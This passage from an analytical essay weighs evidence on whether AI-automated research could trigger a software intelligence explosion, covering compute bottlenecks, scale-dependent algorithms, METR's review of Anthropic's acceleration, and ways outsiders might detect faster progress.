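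The feedback has to outrun diminishing returns, because researchers tend to find the easier improvements first. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expresses the balance between them as a single number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Research inputs include researchers' work and the compute for their experiments. An r of 1 means that each doubling of inputs doubles efficiency once. In the simplest model of full automation, inputs grow in proportion to efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 11 percent less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 19 percent more if r is 0.8. In the chart Davidson uses, the curves with r above 1 rise steeply within five to eight months of automation, while those with r below 1 rise slowly.

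Epoch AI's Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If all research inputs grew that fast and algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, a rough estimate of r would be ln 6 ÷ ln 4, or about 1.3. If efficiency grew only threefold, r would be about 0.8. Both efficiency growth rates are well within the uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' estimate, so these data don't show whether an explosion would happen.

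The history of individual inventions gives the fast view some support. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much compute each one took to develop and how fast the hardware was. The requirement doubled each year among innovations that used significant resources, but he concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

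### The case that hardware still limits the pace

A better research idea is of little use until someone tests it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on both labor and the compute for experiments:

Software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor here includes work by AI. With ten times the labor on the same chips, progress would be 3.5 times as fast. It would be ten times as fast only if research compute also grew tenfold. The exponents are assumptions, and in this kind of formula more labor always speeds up progress, even when compute is fixed, so it may understate how much waiting for chips would slow researchers.

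There may be a second bottleneck in the algorithms themselves. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that most measured gains in pretraining came from a few methods that help much more in large training runs than in small ones. The best example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarizes the comparison with its predecessor, the LSTM:

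| Compute used in training | Compute saved by the transformer |
|---|---|
| About 10^15 FLOP | 6 times |
| About 10^17 FLOP | 28 times |
| The scale of its introduction in 2017 | 91 times, by extrapolation |

A researcher who compared modern models with LSTMs each year would seem to find new algorithmic progress every time, even if nobody had invented anything since the transformer, because the compute saved relative to LSTMs grows with the size of the training run.

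Gundlach and colleagues calculate that algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient from 2017 to 2025 at the growing compute scales that leading developers used. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was 155 times. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months at the growing scale and about every 13 months at the fixed one.

At the 13-month rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of only 1.9 a year. The site that now needs 10,000 H100e would still need about 5,300 after one year and 2,800 after two. It would eventually fall below the detection floor, but much later than in the sixfold case.

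That slower rate is also uncertain. A run of 10^18 FLOP is a hundred-millionth the size of a 10^26 run, and the transformer accounts for nearly all of the gain at that scale, so the rate could be quite different for a lab that kept its training runs at today's size. Forethought also thinks Gundlach and colleagues may understate how much scale matters. They treated mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text, as a twofold saving at any scale, but later work estimated sevenfold or twentyfold savings in larger runs and found that they keep growing with compute.

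An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), included this effect in some of its statistical models but left it out of the main results because the estimated effect was so small. It also assumed that gains don't depend on scale, because there was too little data to test this. The comparison between transformers and LSTMs is stronger evidence because both designs were trained at several scales.

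Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, though, and nobody has measured as cleanly how much it depends on scale. A model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success, so small models may benefit little. Forethought considers the evidence suggestive but inconclusive.

If the effect is strong, better algorithms may have to wait for more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

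C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 100, so C is 10,000. If automated research raises A tenfold, C doesn't change, because the developer lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. If T then doubles to 200, C rises fourfold, to 40,000. In such a world, a large breakthrough would raise capabilities only after new construction, and satellite images would remain a good guide to the pace of progress.

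*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also offers another explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for and find different methods.

Davidson accepts that scale dependence makes past progress look greater than it would have been on fixed chips, but expects the correction to be small. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The older algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model, which suggests a 3.3-fold gain. To find the gain on fixed chips, the company would have to run the 2026 algorithms with 10^25 FLOP. If the older algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain on fixed chips is 2.5-fold.

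On a log scale, this correction lowers the growth rate by about a quarter. Davidson calls that a small effect, and it is much smaller than the gap between 21,400 and 155. But the reduction matters if r is close to the threshold, since it would lower the 1.3 in the earlier calculation to just under 1. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the comparison because only they can run the newest algorithms at several scales.

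Past data probably exaggerate how fast algorithms would improve if chip supplies stopped growing, but they don't show that progress would stop. Forethought points out that methods that only work at large scale could even make an explosion more likely later, because each increase in compute may let researchers find improvements they couldn't have found before.

The same dispute affects which agreements would work. One proposal would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research, partly because it assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If many gains appear only in larger runs, a limit on compute would work better than that assumption suggests. In that case, a plan like *AI 2040*, which lets training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic research, would have a problem, because larger runs would make new methods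 easier to notice.

### What the labs report about their own pace

The best evidence of a recent speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work inside the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

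METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index that Epoch AI built with Ho and colleagues' method. AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

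METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, so this estimate supports the fast view less strongly than it would if compute had stayed the same. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. He counts that extra compute separately and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. In the formula he uses, doubling the labor without adding compute would have made progress only 1.5 times as fast.

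Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements can be true, since AI could be doing a lot of the work while the pace holds steady, perhaps because further improvements are getting harder to find. The October report is better evidence about the pace because it addressed that question directly. It also shows that a finding about Anthropic may not apply to other labs.

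Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, attributes many recent gains to better algorithms and thinks progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs grow little. But he considers compute an important foundation of AI research and development, IT之家 reports. Both views can be true if finding better algorithms takes many experiments. A lab's total research compute would then be a better guide to its future progress than the size of any one training run. Outsiders can estimate that total from company accounts and chip purchases, but not from pictures of a building.

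### Evidence from outside the data center

Test scores are the most direct way to notice progress that leaves no physical trace. In simulations with moderate noise, an index built by Ho and colleagues detected a sudden doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. It also raised false alarms in 38 percent of simulations without any acceleration. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the index caught every one, only about 40 percent of its alarms would be real.

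Ho and colleagues applied the method to historical data and found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just under the twofold threshold for an alarm. That was a few months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The result shows that a large algorithmic change can be visible in scores, although they found this one afterward.

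Benchmark scores leave out models that companies haven't released. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one sudden improvement followed by a return to the old pace, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Benchmarks also cover some skills better than others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

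The price of compute could give an earlier sign. If AI made research much more productive, each hour on a chip would be worth more to a lab, and labs would bid up rental prices or keep more of their chips. Customers might then notice tighter usage limits, slower responses or higher prices. But a popular new product or a memory shortage would have the same effects. Long contracts can keep prices from reflecting a change in the market for years, and a company like Google, which owns most of its chips, can move them to research without paying anyone. Prices also wouldn't reveal an algorithm that lets a lab do better research with fewer chips.

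Labs could publish more about their progress. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's loss curve and a list of the measure's weaknesses.

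The main weakness is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from Kaplan's article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the gap between GPT-4o and the strongest version of o1 equals about 11 months of progress by leading models. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, yet it scores below o1 and o3. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Kaplan also warns that labs could change their loss figures by adjusting the training data or the test format, and that a limit might push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each lab measures loss with its own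 code, so outsiders can compare trends in loss across labs but not the loss figures themselves.

Besides its compute split, Anthropic has begun to publish how much of its research is done by AI and how well people can oversee its agents. These figures address the gap directly, but the company chooses what to count and how to interpret it. METR (2026) reviewed the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

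Evaluators inside a lab can check such claims against data that the company won't publish. In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for research automation, a conclusion nobody could have reached by watching the company's data centers.

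This access has limits too. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material, but readers can't check the reasoning. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers remained uncertain how to combine them.
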